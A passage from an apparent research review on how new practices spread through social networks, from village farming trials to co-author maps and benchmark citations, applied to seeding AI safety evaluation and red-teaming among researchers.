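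When most farmers in the simulation needed two informed contacts, the selected pair was usually two well-connected farmers from the centre of the village network. When one contact was enough, the pair was usually one central farmer and one nearer the edge. A third version also required two contacts but used the locations of people's homes instead of their ties, and it produced pairs who were close to each other but had few contacts.

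| Trained pair | Villages with an untrained adopter, year 2 | Villages with an untrained adopter, year 3 | Untrained farmers using pits, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' choice | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |
| Two central farmers | 67% | 85% | 11% |
| One central, one nearer the edge | 58% | 73% | 8% |
| Chosen by location | 53% | 73% | 9% |

Two central farmers were clearly better than the advisers' choice at getting the method started. The advisers' choice is a demanding comparison because the advisers knew things the researchers didn't, such as who was keen. But the relevant comparison for thresholds is between two central farmers and a pair with one central farmer and one nearer the edge, and those differences in the table could all be due to chance. Two central farmers did significantly better than the mixed pair in year 3 in villages where pit planting was least familiar, but this was one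 of several such comparisons.

The trial also compared individual farmers who had ties to trained farmers with farmers whose contacts would have been trained under a different selection rule. In the first year, ties to both trained farmers made people 8 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting, while a tie to only one made almost no difference. The results for use are much less certain. In the second year, use was 3.9 points higher among farmers with ties to both and 1.2 points higher among those with a tie to one, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). By the third year, neither group clearly differed from farmers without such ties.

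Beaman and colleagues see the many villages where no untrained farmers adopted the method as a sign of complex contagion, because simple contagion rarely fails so completely in their simulations. But another reason may be that only 30% of the trained farmers used the method themselves in the first year. If the two trained farmers in a village decided independently, neither used it in about half of the villages, and their neighbours had no pits to look at. Low adoption by trained farmers cannot explain the differences between the four groups, since they were equally likely to adopt in all of them, but it makes the failures weaker evidence that people needed a second contact.

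Neither experiment compared clustered seeds directly with central ones, but SNARE, a trial among dialysis patients in the United States, tried to. Gillespie, Gayner and colleagues (2026, *Unraveling the Hemodialysis Patient Network*) trained eight patients to pursue a kidney transplant and to ask people to donate. Four came to the clinic on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and were central, meaning they linked patients who otherwise had no connection. The other four came on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays and were clustered, meaning many of their contacts had ties to each other.

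Nine months later, patients who shared days with the clustered seeds had advanced an average of 0.9 steps along an eight-step path to a transplant, while those who shared days with the central seeds had moved back an average of 0.4. The difference of 1.4 steps was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

This is very weak evidence for clustering. The pandemic cut the trial to one clinic, and only 22 patients completed it, seven of whom were seeds. Without the seeds, the difference falls to about 0.9 steps and is not significant (*p* = 0.29). (The paper prints an average of −1.7 for the untrained patients in the central group, but its other figures imply −0.17.) The researchers did not assign patients to days at random, and 69% of the clustered group had incomes above $20,000, compared with 22% of the central group. One of the central seeds also died, and few of the eligible patients on the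 central seeds' days had direct ties to each other.

### When one contact is unlikely to be enough but might be

The ring example treats adoption after a single contact as either certain or impossible. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2025) allows for any probability in between. At each exposure to an adopting contact, a person adopts with probability *p*₁ until they have met a certain number of adopters, and with a higher probability *p*₂ from then on. Wan, Riedl and Lazer simulate the model on clustered and random networks of the same size, in which everyone has the same number of contacts.

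Random ties have more reach, because they lead to people who have not yet heard of the practice. Clustered ties give more reinforcement, because they lead to the same people repeatedly. A practice can spread through a random network without any reinforcement if each adopter persuades at least one new person on average. If everyone has *k* contacts and stays influential for *T* rounds after adopting, this requires

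(*k* − 1) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᵀ] ≥ 1.

With ten contacts, *p*₁ must be at least 11% if there is only one round of influence, but 2.3% per round is enough if there are five. A researcher who uses a test for months in view of her colleagues has many rounds to persuade them, so a small chance each time could be enough.

Clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population for at most 22% of the combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and only when *p*₂ was almost twice *p*₁ or more. Wan and colleagues note that in studies of peer influence, *p*₂ is rarely more than twice *p*₁. They can still explain Centola's result, because his participants had few contacts and each message probably had a short-lived effect, and both conditions favour clustering.

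The 22% is a share of the combinations in a model, so the share among real practices may differ. Clustering helps most where *p*₁ is near zero and *p*₂ is high, which may often be true of demanding or risky practices. The simulations also compare networks rather than choices of seeds. When they required reinforcement, they started with neighbouring seeds in both kinds of network. A trainer can choose whom to train but can't change how researchers are connected.

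The best placement for two seeds on the ring depends on whether adoption after one contact is unlikely or extremely rare. Suppose people usually need two adopting contacts but have a 10% chance per round of adopting after only one. If the seeds are on opposite sides of the ring, each has four contacts, and the chance that at least one of them adopts in a given round is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Each seed therefore gains a partner after about three rounds on average, and the practice starts to spread. With two clusters growing instead of one, opposite seeds reach everyone sooner on average than adjacent seeds would. If the chance of adopting after one contact is 1%, the average wait for a partner is about 25 rounds, and adjacent seeds would have reached everyone long before then.

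Lazzaro and colleagues' simulations, which used thresholds measured in their participants, also favour reach, since random ties never reduced the spread. But when the gamble was unattractive or its odds were entirely unknown, it hardly spread in any network. For a practice like that, making the benefits clearer would help more than placing seeds well.

When the threshold is unknown, clustering seeds may be riskier than it looks in the ring, where the worst result of clustering is a delay of three rounds and the worst result of scattering is that nobody adopts. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulated firms that copy their more successful peers. When one successful example was enough, clustered seeds set off rapid, widespread adoption in 16% of runs, compared with 47% for random seeds and 86% to 88% for seeds with many contacts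 or a bridging position. When firms needed at least two examples and had 50 contacts each, clustering helped, but about 0.5% to 2% of all firms had to start as adopters, compared with 0.1% when one example was enough.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions about firms. Still, several small clusters look like a sensible compromise when the adoption threshold is unknown. Seeding one pair in each of five laboratories would give their colleagues two people to learn from and still reach five parts of the field.

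### Benchmarks, red-teaming and delayed releases

The likely thresholds below are inferences from this evidence, not measurements. They assume that thresholds rise with cost, uncertainty and social risk.

| Practice | Cost and risk of trying it | How easily colleagues can judge it | Likely threshold | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a ready-made benchmark | A few hours; little social risk | Easily, since it produces a score the same day | One adopting colleague | Scattered, one per group |
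| Red-teaming a model | Days or weeks; may embarrass the team | With difficulty, since finding no faults may mean a safe model or a poor search | Two or three | Pairs or small teams |
| Delaying a release over a safety concern | Lost revenue or credit; conflict with managers | Hardly at all, since nobody sees the harm that a delay prevented | Several, including somebody with authority | A whole team, if seeding works at all |

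For benchmarks, the threshold of one adopting colleague applies only to a researcher's first run. Getting researchers to run them routinely may take more than one, as the chlorine results in Honduras and the return visits in Centola's forum suggest. A programme that wants laboratories to test every model might therefore train pairs of colleagues, even for a benchmark that is easy to run.

One colleague's success with red-teaming could be luck, so an unsure researcher may want a second opinion. Two seeds in the same laboratory can provide one and help beginners learn the craft. Ideally, they would work on different models so that their experience is independent.

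The threshold model fits the decision to delay a release least well, because a team or company makes that decision rather than one engineer. The contacts who influence it may also be rival companies, since a company loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too. Training a few well-liked engineers would do little about either problem.

Before choosing its seeds, a programme could check these guesses cheaply by adapting the urn experiment. It would ask a sample of researchers whether they would run a given test if none, one, two, three or four of their closest colleagues already did. People may misjudge what they would do, but even rough answers would help show whether most researchers need one colleague or several to go first.

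## How do new practices spread among scientists and software engineers?

The trials so far involved villagers, pupils, patients and doctors. Scientists and software engineers are more like AI researchers, but the evidence about them is weaker because almost none of it comes from randomised trials. Most studies show only that connected people tend to use the same tools and methods, which can happen even if they don't influence each other.

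### Influence, similarity and shared employers

Colleagues may share a practice because similar people seek each other out (homophily) or because their employer requires it.

Homophily alone can make a practice look strongly contagious in a survey. In a hypothetical field, half of the researchers care about safety, and 80% of them run safety tests, compared with 10% of the others. Everyone has the same number of co-authors, works only with people who share their view, and influences nobody. Even so, 72% of the co-authors of people who run the tests also run them, compared with only 23% of the co-authors of people who don't.

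The order in which people adopt a practice is weak evidence that it spread from one to another. If the keenest researchers start in one year and their slightly less keen co-authors start in the next, the practice will seem to have passed between them. A company that makes a test compulsory for one team at a time would create the same sequence. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured similarities between people.

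### Shorthand passed between co-authors

*Tracing the Use of Practices through Networks of Collaboration* (Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg, 2017) tracks the use of macros among scientists who write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system. Macros are short names that scientists define for formulas or symbols that are tedious to type, and their full text appears in the paper's source file. The researchers searched more than a million papers posted to the arXiv, an online archive, between 1991 and November 2015, and kept macros that were longer than 20 characters and had at least 30 users. Two people are unlikely to come up with the same such macro independently.

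The researchers counted a scientist as inheriting a macro if the scientist first used it in a paper co-written with someone who had already used it. If Ana uses a macro in 2001, Ben first uses it in a paper with Ana in 2003, and Chen first uses it in a paper with Ben in 2006, the macro has travelled two steps. For many macros, chains like this connected a large share of all users to one early paper.

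The macros spread slowly. A macro could take years to move one step and a decade or more to reach the end of the chain. One macro for the luminosity of the sun appeared in a paper from 1994 and reached the sixth step in 2014, an average of more than three years per step. Copying a macro takes seconds, so effort can't explain the delay. The researchers counted a step only when two people posted a joint paper, so the pace partly reflects how often scientists start working with somebody new. AI researchers publish quickly, but a safety practice that spread only through joint papers would also have to wait for new collaborations.

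Homophily can't easily explain why two people use the same string of more than 20 characters. But co-authors share one source file, so everybody on the paper counts as a user even if only one person typed the macro. Rotabi and colleagues acknowledge that a single inheritance is weak evidence about the person who received the macro. The evidence is stronger when that person later uses the macro in a paper with someone new. Even then, the macro may come from a template that a whole laboratory shares.

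The idea for the study came from the historian David Kaiser, who had traced the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that help physicists organise long calculations. Most physicists who used the diagrams in the first decade had worked closely with someone who already used them. This remained true years after instructions were published. Young researchers learned the method at the Institute for Advanced Study, then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Physicists who worked with users of the diagrams probably also worked on problems that called for them, so their similar research may explain part of the pattern. Still, the diagrams are a closer precedent for red-teaming than macros are, because using the diagrams and red-teaming are both skills that take practice.

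### An invitation to review a paper

A much briefer contact can also have a small effect. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied about 551,000 invitations to review papers for a leading medical journal between 2012 and 2022. Each email gave the paper's title, abstract and authors. About 18% of recipients agreed to review, 45% clicked a link to decline, and 37% never replied.

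The researchers left out the people who agreed, because that group had already cited the paper's corresponding author much more often than the others had. They compared people who declined, who had probably seen the abstract, with people who never replied, who probably had not. Before the invitation, both groups cited the author at almost the same rate. Afterwards, those who declined cited the author 14% more often, or 12% more after adjusting for seniority, earlier collaboration and similar factors. By the fifth year the gap was 29%.

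In absolute terms, the 14% is about one extra citation a year for every 480 people who declined. Citing a paper is also much easier than adopting a method from it, and the study did not measure whether anybody used the ideas.

Editors invite people who work on similar topics, so homophily would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The study's estimates imply that even people who never replied cited the author more than twice as often after the invitation as before, and such a comparison would have attributed that whole increase to the invitation. Comparing two groups of invited people removes most of this problem. Shared employers are an unlikely explanation because journals usually avoid asking an author's colleagues.

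However, people who bother to decline may follow new research more closely than people who ignore the email. Wang and colleagues therefore used the day of sending, because invitations sent at weekends got fewer replies. If that day is unrelated to the recipient, it determines almost at random who sees the abstract. This method gave an effect more than ten times as large, which the researchers consider more credible. But it implies that seeing an abstract more than doubles the rate at which people cite its author, which is hard to believe. The researchers also defined weekends by the recipient's local time, so an email sent from New York on Friday afternoon counts as a weekend invitation in Tokyo. People invited at weekends may therefore live in different places and have different citing habits.

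### Seeing colleagues use security tools

Security tools check software for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They are a good comparison for safety evaluation because their benefit is often that something bad doesn't happen, which is hard to notice. In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues asked software developers whether they used such tools and how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with various statements. Each odds ratio below shows how much the odds of using the tools rose with each extra point of agreement.

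| Statement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Has seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| Superiors expect the developer to use them | 4.37 |
| They make the job easier, or would | 3.62 |
| People who use them have more prestige in the organisation | 3.16 |
| Often learns about them from other developers | 2.44 |
| Often learns about them from managers | 2.41 |
| Works on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

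For a developer with a 50% chance of using the tools, one more point of agreement with the first statement corresponds to a chance of 82%, compared with only 60% for the last statement. In a single model of all 39 statements analysed, having seen others use the tools was still the strongest predictor.

The sample probably exaggerates this result. At the 14 companies surveyed, 64 of 194 developers used security tools at least occasionally. The other respondents came from five mailing lists for people who use particular security tools, and 59 of those 61 used them. Almost half of the tool users therefore came from lists where people discuss such tools, so they had seen what others do with them. The mailing lists can't fully explain the link, though, because it also appeared among the company developers alone.

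Shared employers are a serious rival explanation, because a company that requires a security tool makes its developers use it and also lets them see their colleagues use it. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, says in NC State University's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers* that peer influence and corporate culture had the strongest links with use. The survey can't separate the two. Developers who like these tools may also seek each other out (homophily), and people who use a tool are more likely to notice when others do.

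Members of the same team had earlier interviewed 42 professional developers. Some trusted developers with strong online reputations as much as they trusted their own colleagues. An opinion leader for engineers may therefore be someone they have never met, who would not appear on any map of their workplace. But developers may follow people online because they already agree with them, so their trust does not show that a well-known developer changed what they do. Employers clearly mattered, since all the interviewees whose company required security tools used them.

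In the later survey, by contrast, respondents typically trusted what managers and other developers told them about a security tool, were neutral about blogs and technical websites, and distrusted advertisements. However, managers helped hand out the survey, which may have made the answers about them more favorable.

### Developer tools on npm

The largest study of engineers tracked software projects instead of people. *Heard It through the Gitvine* (Lamba, Trockman and colleagues, 2020) used data on 168,510 projects from npm, a collection of reusable JavaScript packages. The projects were on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers studied 12 tools that check code quality, for example by running tests whenever the code changes. They dated each adoption to when the tool's badge first appeared on the project's front page.

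For each tool, they estimated how quickly projects adopted it. They counted two projects as linked if the same developer had contributed code to both, if a contributor to one had subscribed to updates from the other ("watching" it), or if one relied on the other's code. The table shows hazard ratios for the six tools that the paper reports in detail. A hazard ratio of 2 means projects adopted the tool at twice the rate. The middle two columns show the ratio for each 2.7-fold rise in the number of linked projects that already used the tool.

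| Tool | Linked by a shared developer | Linked by code | Already uses a competing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis | 1.37 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Circle | 2.14 | 1.65 | 0.09 |
| Codeship | 2.63 | 1.27 (not significant) | 0.16 |
| Appveyor | 1.92 | 1.95 | 0.97 (not significant) |
| Coveralls | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.13 (not significant) |
| Codeclimate | 1.86 | 1.86 | 2.36 |

Already using one tool could be a strong barrier to adopting a competing one. Travis, Circle and Codeship do the same job, and projects that already used a competing tool adopted them at rates 84% to 99% lower than projects that did not. Appveyor is made for Windows, so a project may add it to another tool instead of switching. If adoption of benchmarks follows the same pattern as Travis and Circle, a seed will find it much easier to introduce a benchmark to a team that has none than to replace one the team already uses.

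Shared developers were clearly linked to adoption for all six tools. But a shared developer is one person who worked on both projects, so a tool can spread without anyone being persuaded, as when a developer sets up Travis on her first project and then on her second. The link is therefore good evidence that people take their habits to new projects, but weaker evidence that they influence their colleagues.

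The study can't rule out the influence of shared employers either. The researchers considered adjusting for how many other projects in the same organisation used the tool, but left this out because it overlapped too much with the ties through shared developers. An organisation that adopts a tool for all its projects would therefore look like contagion. The researchers did adjust for how similar the projects' descriptions and code requirements were, which reduces the problem of homophily but can't capture every similarity, such as a shared enthusiasm for testing.

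Lamba and colleagues recommend making tools more visible to encourage adoption, but their results give this only limited support. Watching a project that used a tool should have made the tool visible, yet for five of the six tools it had no clear link with adoption or was linked with slower adoption. For the sixth, Appveyor, the associated increase in adoption was only 7%. The study detected only adoptions that a project displayed, so it could not compare them with hidden ones.

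They also conclude that there is no threshold and each additional exposure makes adoption more likely. But they modelled the rate of adoption as a smooth function of the number of adopting neighbours, so they could not have detected a sudden jump after the second or third. Simple badges, such as one showing a project's licence, did not seem to need less social exposure than the tools did, which the researchers take as a sign that complexity is not much of an obstacle. However, all 12 tools were free online and designed to work with GitHub, so the study provides little evidence about a practice as demanding as red-teaming.

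Early adopters were somewhat more prominent than other developers. Each additional 1,000 followers on GitHub was associated with 10% higher odds of being among the first 16% to adopt any badge, a negligible difference for a developer with a few dozen followers. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people may gain followers after they adopt new tools.

### Open science and mistaken beliefs about colleagues

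Open science practices include posting data and code online and preregistration, which means publishing hypotheses or planned analyses before a study begins. Like safety evaluation, these practices take up researchers' time and can reveal mistakes. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (Ferguson, Littman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,257 researchers in economics, political science, psychology and sociology, who were either authors in leading journals or doctoral students at highly ranked North American universities. They reported what they thought of these practices, whether they had used them, and what they believed about others in their discipline.

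Many more researchers supported open science practices than had used them. While 88% supported posting data or code, 52% had ever done it. For preregistration, the figures were 58% and 25%. But use had grown quickly. Among researchers who had doctorates by 2009, the share who had ever used at least one open science practice rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020, by their own recollection.

The researchers checked many of these answers by searching the web for posted data and preregistrations. They confirmed more than 91% of economists' answers and about 75% to 80% of psychologists'. Automated searches of the main online archives missed 70% of the data and code that people had posted. A seeding programme that relied on software to count adoptions could also undercount them.

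In all four disciplines, respondents' estimates of how many colleagues posted data or code were lower than the share who reported doing so. Respondents also underestimated their colleagues' support, particularly for preregistration. Part of this gap may arise because respondents estimated how many researchers in their whole discipline use a practice, while the comparison figure was the share of a fairly elite sample who had used it at least once. A respondent who thought that 30% of economists regularly post their data could have been right.

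If the misperception is real, a programme could correct it without any seeds. Suppose seven of a laboratory's ten researchers favour a safety test, and each of the seven would speak up for it if they thought at least half of their colleagues agreed. Nobody speaks up, because each of them thinks only two or three colleagues do. An anonymous survey would show the seven that they are in the majority, and they could speak up the same day.

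A seeding programme would train one or two of the laboratory's ten members, whose example might then bring in the others. This can work even if most of the laboratory starts out indifferent, because the trained members bring new skills and arguments. Correcting beliefs about colleagues' views and practices adds neither, so it helps only where support already exists, people underestimate it, and they care what their colleagues think. It can also backfire, because researchers who learn that a practice is rarer than they thought may see less reason to take it up. Ferguson and colleagues did not test whether correcting these beliefs changes behaviour.

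Their survey can't show whether open science spread from colleague to colleague either, because it did not map ties between researchers. Open science practices were most common among researchers who run experiments. These researchers probably work with each other, but they may also have more need for preregistration. Journals, universities and funders that required open data could also have raised use among many researchers at once.

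*Awareness and use of open research practices* (Pennington, Norris and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between awareness and use across more countries and disciplines. It surveyed 3,017 researchers in 45 countries about 11 practices. More than half had heard of each of nine practices, but publishing with free access for readers was the only one that more than half had used. Fewer than half had used open data, although *10th edition of State of Open Data report released* (Research Information) reports that 80.9% of respondents to a different survey supported it.

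The recruitment probably made open research look more common than it is. According to a review on the site PREreview, the researchers found participants through Reproducibility Networks, groups that promote reliable research, and most respondents were European. The sample reflects homophily, since people in such networks tend to know others who share their interests. Use among ordinary researchers is probably even lower than the low use reported.

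The most useful result for a seeding programme may be what respondents said would help them. Their five most popular answers included incentives from funders, institutions and regulators; dedicated funding; recognition in hiring and promotion; training; and information. A trained colleague can provide training and information but usually can't control the others. People who know a practice and still don't use it may need more than a colleague's example.

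## Who are the opinion leaders in AI safety evaluation, and what have they spread?

In villages and hospitals, researchers usually found opinion leaders by asking people whom they turned to for advice. Nobody appears to have done this for safety evaluation among machine learning researchers, so the evidence on who leads them is indirect and comes mostly from records of who writes papers together, whose benchmarks others cite, and whose posts draw attention to new work.

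### A map of safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025) made the largest map of the field in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Safety included subjects such as deception, loss of control and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), while ethics included subjects such as bias, privacy and accountability. The map links coauthors and includes the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the papers. Going by keywords, 1,233 of them worked only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics and 2,328 on both.

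Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author ties joined two people from the same community, which was their measure of homophily. If the specialists had picked co-authors without regard to community, the share would have been about 51%, since the two communities are similar in size.

The overall figure of 83.1% seems to exclude ties to people who work on both safety and ethics, who make up half the people on the map. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their ties with each other, and ethics specialists had 68.2%. These two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if ties to people who work on both are left out. Such people could carry a practice from one community to the other, so excluding them makes the communities look more separate than they are. However, the safety keywords include common words such as "testing" and "validation", so some ethics specialists may wrongly count as working on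 both.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, a few dozen people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics specialists. A path is a chain of people in which each has written a paper with the next, and the shortest path has the fewest links. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have never worked together but share a co-author, that co-author is on the shortest path between them.

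Most of these few dozen people's prominence in the network is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics, although they look like natural seeds. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. People with many co-authors are on many short paths in almost any network.

They then removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors. Homophily rose slightly, to 85.8%, and the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero. They describe this as extreme fragility, but the share also fell to zero in the shuffled network, presumably because the 100 people removed included the whole top 1%. The share running through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 81.8%, less than in the shuffled network (86.4% to 77.5%). These figures don't show that the links between the communities are unusually fragile. They also don't show how many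 pairs of researchers were left with no path between them.

The distances between people matter more for a seeding programme. Only 23.6% of pairs of safety specialists were within five links of each other. The figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics specialists and 16.9% for mixed pairs. If a testing habit spread only through joint papers, at roughly the pace of the LaTeX macros, it would take many years to spread through even the safety community.

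### What joint papers leave out

The map excludes the conference papers that were on neither safety nor ethics, about 94% of the total. It therefore omits a safety researcher's ties to colleagues who work on, say, image generation, unless they also wrote a safety or ethics paper together. A programme would need those ties most, because it is meant to reach people who don't yet test their models for harm.

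The map also misses most contact at work because it links people only through joint publications. It shows no tie between two engineers who share a test script every day but publish nothing together, and it links any two people on a forty-author paper, even if they have never spoken. Roytburg and Miller also left out company technical reports and papers that had not gone through a conference, where much of the safety testing of commercial models is exclusively reported.

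Other influence doesn't appear in publications. A researcher may choose a test because somebody recommended it in a private chat. The maintainer of a popular testing library can decide how thousands of people run their evaluations by choosing the default settings. A map of co-authors probably leaves out these leaders.

### Prominent authors and popular benchmarks

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for what popular safety benchmarks have in common. They found 31 benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Thirteen were about hallucination (confident false statements), twelve about jailbreaks and six about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. To compare older and newer benchmarks fairly, they used citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

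Benchmarks with prominent authors had more citations. The researchers took the highest h-index among each benchmark's authors. (An h-index of 40 means that a researcher has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) The rank correlation between this h-index and citation density was 0.71, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. A company's involvement made no clear difference.

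This correlation is weak evidence that a prominent author makes other people adopt a benchmark. As Chu and colleagues point out, prominent researchers may simply do better work. The h-index is also calculated from citation counts, so the correlation partly reflects that people whose papers usually attract citations attract them for benchmarks too.

Benchmarks whose code ran also had a higher citation density than those without public code (*p* = 0.004), as did the subset whose code ran without changes (*p* = 0.005). Benchmarks whose code needed changes did not clearly differ from those without public code or those whose code ran unchanged. These results are correlational, so the study does not show that repairing a faulty script would increase citations.

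Benchmarks' scores on automated checks of code style, errors and ease of maintenance had no clear link with citations. But only 27 benchmarks had public repositories, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

Two doctoral researchers tried to run all 31 benchmarks, allowing up to four hours for each. Only 39% ran without changes. The paper's other figures imply that seven benchmarks had no code to run, so about half of the 24 with code ran unchanged. Setting up and running the scripts that worked still took about two hours on average. Common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and references to folders that did not exist.

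A seed who has already fixed such faults can save a colleague those two hours, which may increase adoption more than the seed's fame would. But the two testers fixed the same fault, a change in OpenAI's software library, in different ways. One rewrote the benchmark's code according to OpenAI's instructions, and the other worked around the change or altered the library itself. Two laboratories whose fixes differed in this way might publish scores that are not strictly comparable, although Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the scores changed.

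Only two of the 31 benchmarks (6%) included ethical considerations in their repositories. JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, has an archive of 940 successful jailbreak responses, including phishing instructions, with no warning or access limits. Anyone who shares such an archive also spreads the harmful text, although a warning would do little to stop a criminal and the responses come from models that are now several generations old.

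All the findings about popularity depend on citations, which are a weak measure of use. A researcher can cite a benchmark as background without running it, or cite it to criticise it, and a company can run it on every model without publishing anything about it. Chu and colleagues concede that nobody can measure adoption directly, because there is no central record of who uses which benchmark. They also counted the stars GitHub users give to projects they like, but the rank correlation between stars per day and citations per day was only 0.47, so at least one of the two must be a poor guide to use. Benchmark developers may not know who uses their work either, as Li and colleagues found in interviews with some who did not use published benchmarks themselves.

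### Two people who share other people's papers

Some people influence what researchers read without writing the papers themselves, so a map of co-authors would miss them. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two such people, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly post new machine learning papers to large audiences on X. The researchers matched each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing.

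| Shared by | Matched papers | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The two rows are not independent, since AK also shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki did.

Both men choose what to share, so they may have picked papers that would have done well anyway. They can't have waited to see which papers became popular, because they shared half of them within a day of their appearance. Conference reviewers also didn't clearly prefer the shared papers, whose scores did not differ significantly from the others' in the 939 pairs with review scores.

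Weissburg and colleagues used the review scores to correct for hidden differences between shared and unshared papers. They calculated how much more often shared papers were highly cited, then subtracted how much more often they had high review scores. For example, if 60% of shared papers and 42% of unshared papers were highly cited, while 52% and 50% had high review scores, the estimated effect would be 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points. In the real data, before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations. The corrected estimates were smaller but still clearly above zero.

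The correction works only if hidden differences affect citations and review scores equally. That is doubtful, because a striking demonstration or a famous company's name may attract readers without impressing reviewers. The researchers also cite two randomised trials, from 2016 and 2023, in which promoting papers on social media had no clear effect on citations. Those trials were in other fields and reached much smaller audiences, so they don't refute the result, but the true effect is probably smaller than the medians suggest.

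The shared papers were about machine learning in general, and the outcome measured was again citations. Thousands of people can learn from a post that a new red-teaming method exists, but they can't get help from it while they practise the method. Accounts like these are therefore more promising for announcing a ready-made benchmark than for spreading a skill.

### When leaders recommend a poor test

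Attention does not seem to depend much on quality in these studies. The papers that AK and Komatsuzaki shared were cited more but did not have clearly better reviews, and benchmarks by prominent authors were cited more but did not have clearly better code. However, a benchmark can measure the right or wrong thing regardless of how well its code is written, so what it measures is a more serious concern than the quality of its code.

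In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues criticize some safety benchmarks for mainly tracking how capable a model is. Roytburg and Miller cite the paper as a critique of using benchmarks and red-teaming to stand in for safety. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about common misconceptions, and one model answers 60 correctly while its successor answers 80. The new model may be just as likely to deceive people, but the developer can present its greater knowledge as progress on safety.

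Safety and capability do overlap. A model that makes fewer mistakes about medicines is safer for patients, even if only because it knows more. But a benchmark whose scores rise with capability can't reveal dangers that also rise with capability, such as skill at hacking. Hallucination benchmarks, which made up 13 of Chu and colleagues' 31, seem especially open to this criticism because knowledge helps a model avoid false statements.

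If a respected researcher persuaded ten laboratories to run the misconceptions benchmark, a seeding programme would record ten adoptions. All ten laboratories would probably see their scores improve with each new model, and some might decide that they no longer needed harder tests. The programme would then have succeeded by its own measure but made testing worse. Seeds could reduce this risk by first comparing how the benchmark and a general test of ability rank the same models. If the rankings are nearly identical, the benchmark adds little to what the laboratories already know about safety.

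Close ties between researchers can make a poor test harder to spot. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community maintains itself. It describes how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and in threats to humanity's survival have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. This community recruits people and develops its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

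In an interview with Hendrix for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed called the AI safety community "tight-knit". Ahmed is a critic of the community's influence, and the study describes practices but does not count ties. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes a separate community, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says that attention and money are concentrating around a few names, even though 2024 was a record year for new organisations.

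This seems inconsistent with the map of co-authors, on which fewer than a quarter of safety specialists were within five links of each other, probably because the two studies cover different people. Roytburg and Miller counted anyone whose papers used certain keywords, including many who have probably never visited the forums. Ahmed and colleagues studied a narrower group, whose members know each other in ways that joint papers don't show. Leaders in that group may have little influence on everyone else who publishes on safety, and even less on other machine learning researchers.

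A demanding practice can spread quickly within a close group, because people who wait for several colleagues to go first will soon see them do so. But those colleagues may all be repeating one person's opinion. The unsure researcher in the earlier example needed two independent favourable verdicts before she would run a new safety test. If her second colleague is only repeating what the first wrote on a forum, and she doesn't know it, she will run a test that only one person has judged.

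Independent checks would help, but they may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' aims compatible with human values. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside red-teaming study of its central claim. Navaie judged the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh because other teams usually replicate a result after publication, too late for the original paper to cite the replication.

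### Improving tests that people already share

Sharing an imperfect test also has advantages. When many teams run the same benchmark, some of them will notice its faults, and a correction can reach all of them. Outsiders can't find the faults in a laboratory's private test.

Many of the known faults are also easy to fix. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has a checklist that recommends treating benchmarks as "evolving instruments". Developers should number the versions of every component, report margins of error, and acknowledge that passing does not guarantee safety against risks the benchmark doesn't test. Chu and colleagues advise developers to specify the library versions their code needs, include a small example that runs quickly, and check periodically that everything still works. A seed with some programming skill could make several of these repairs and offer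 them to the benchmark's developers, so that later users don't have to repeat the work.

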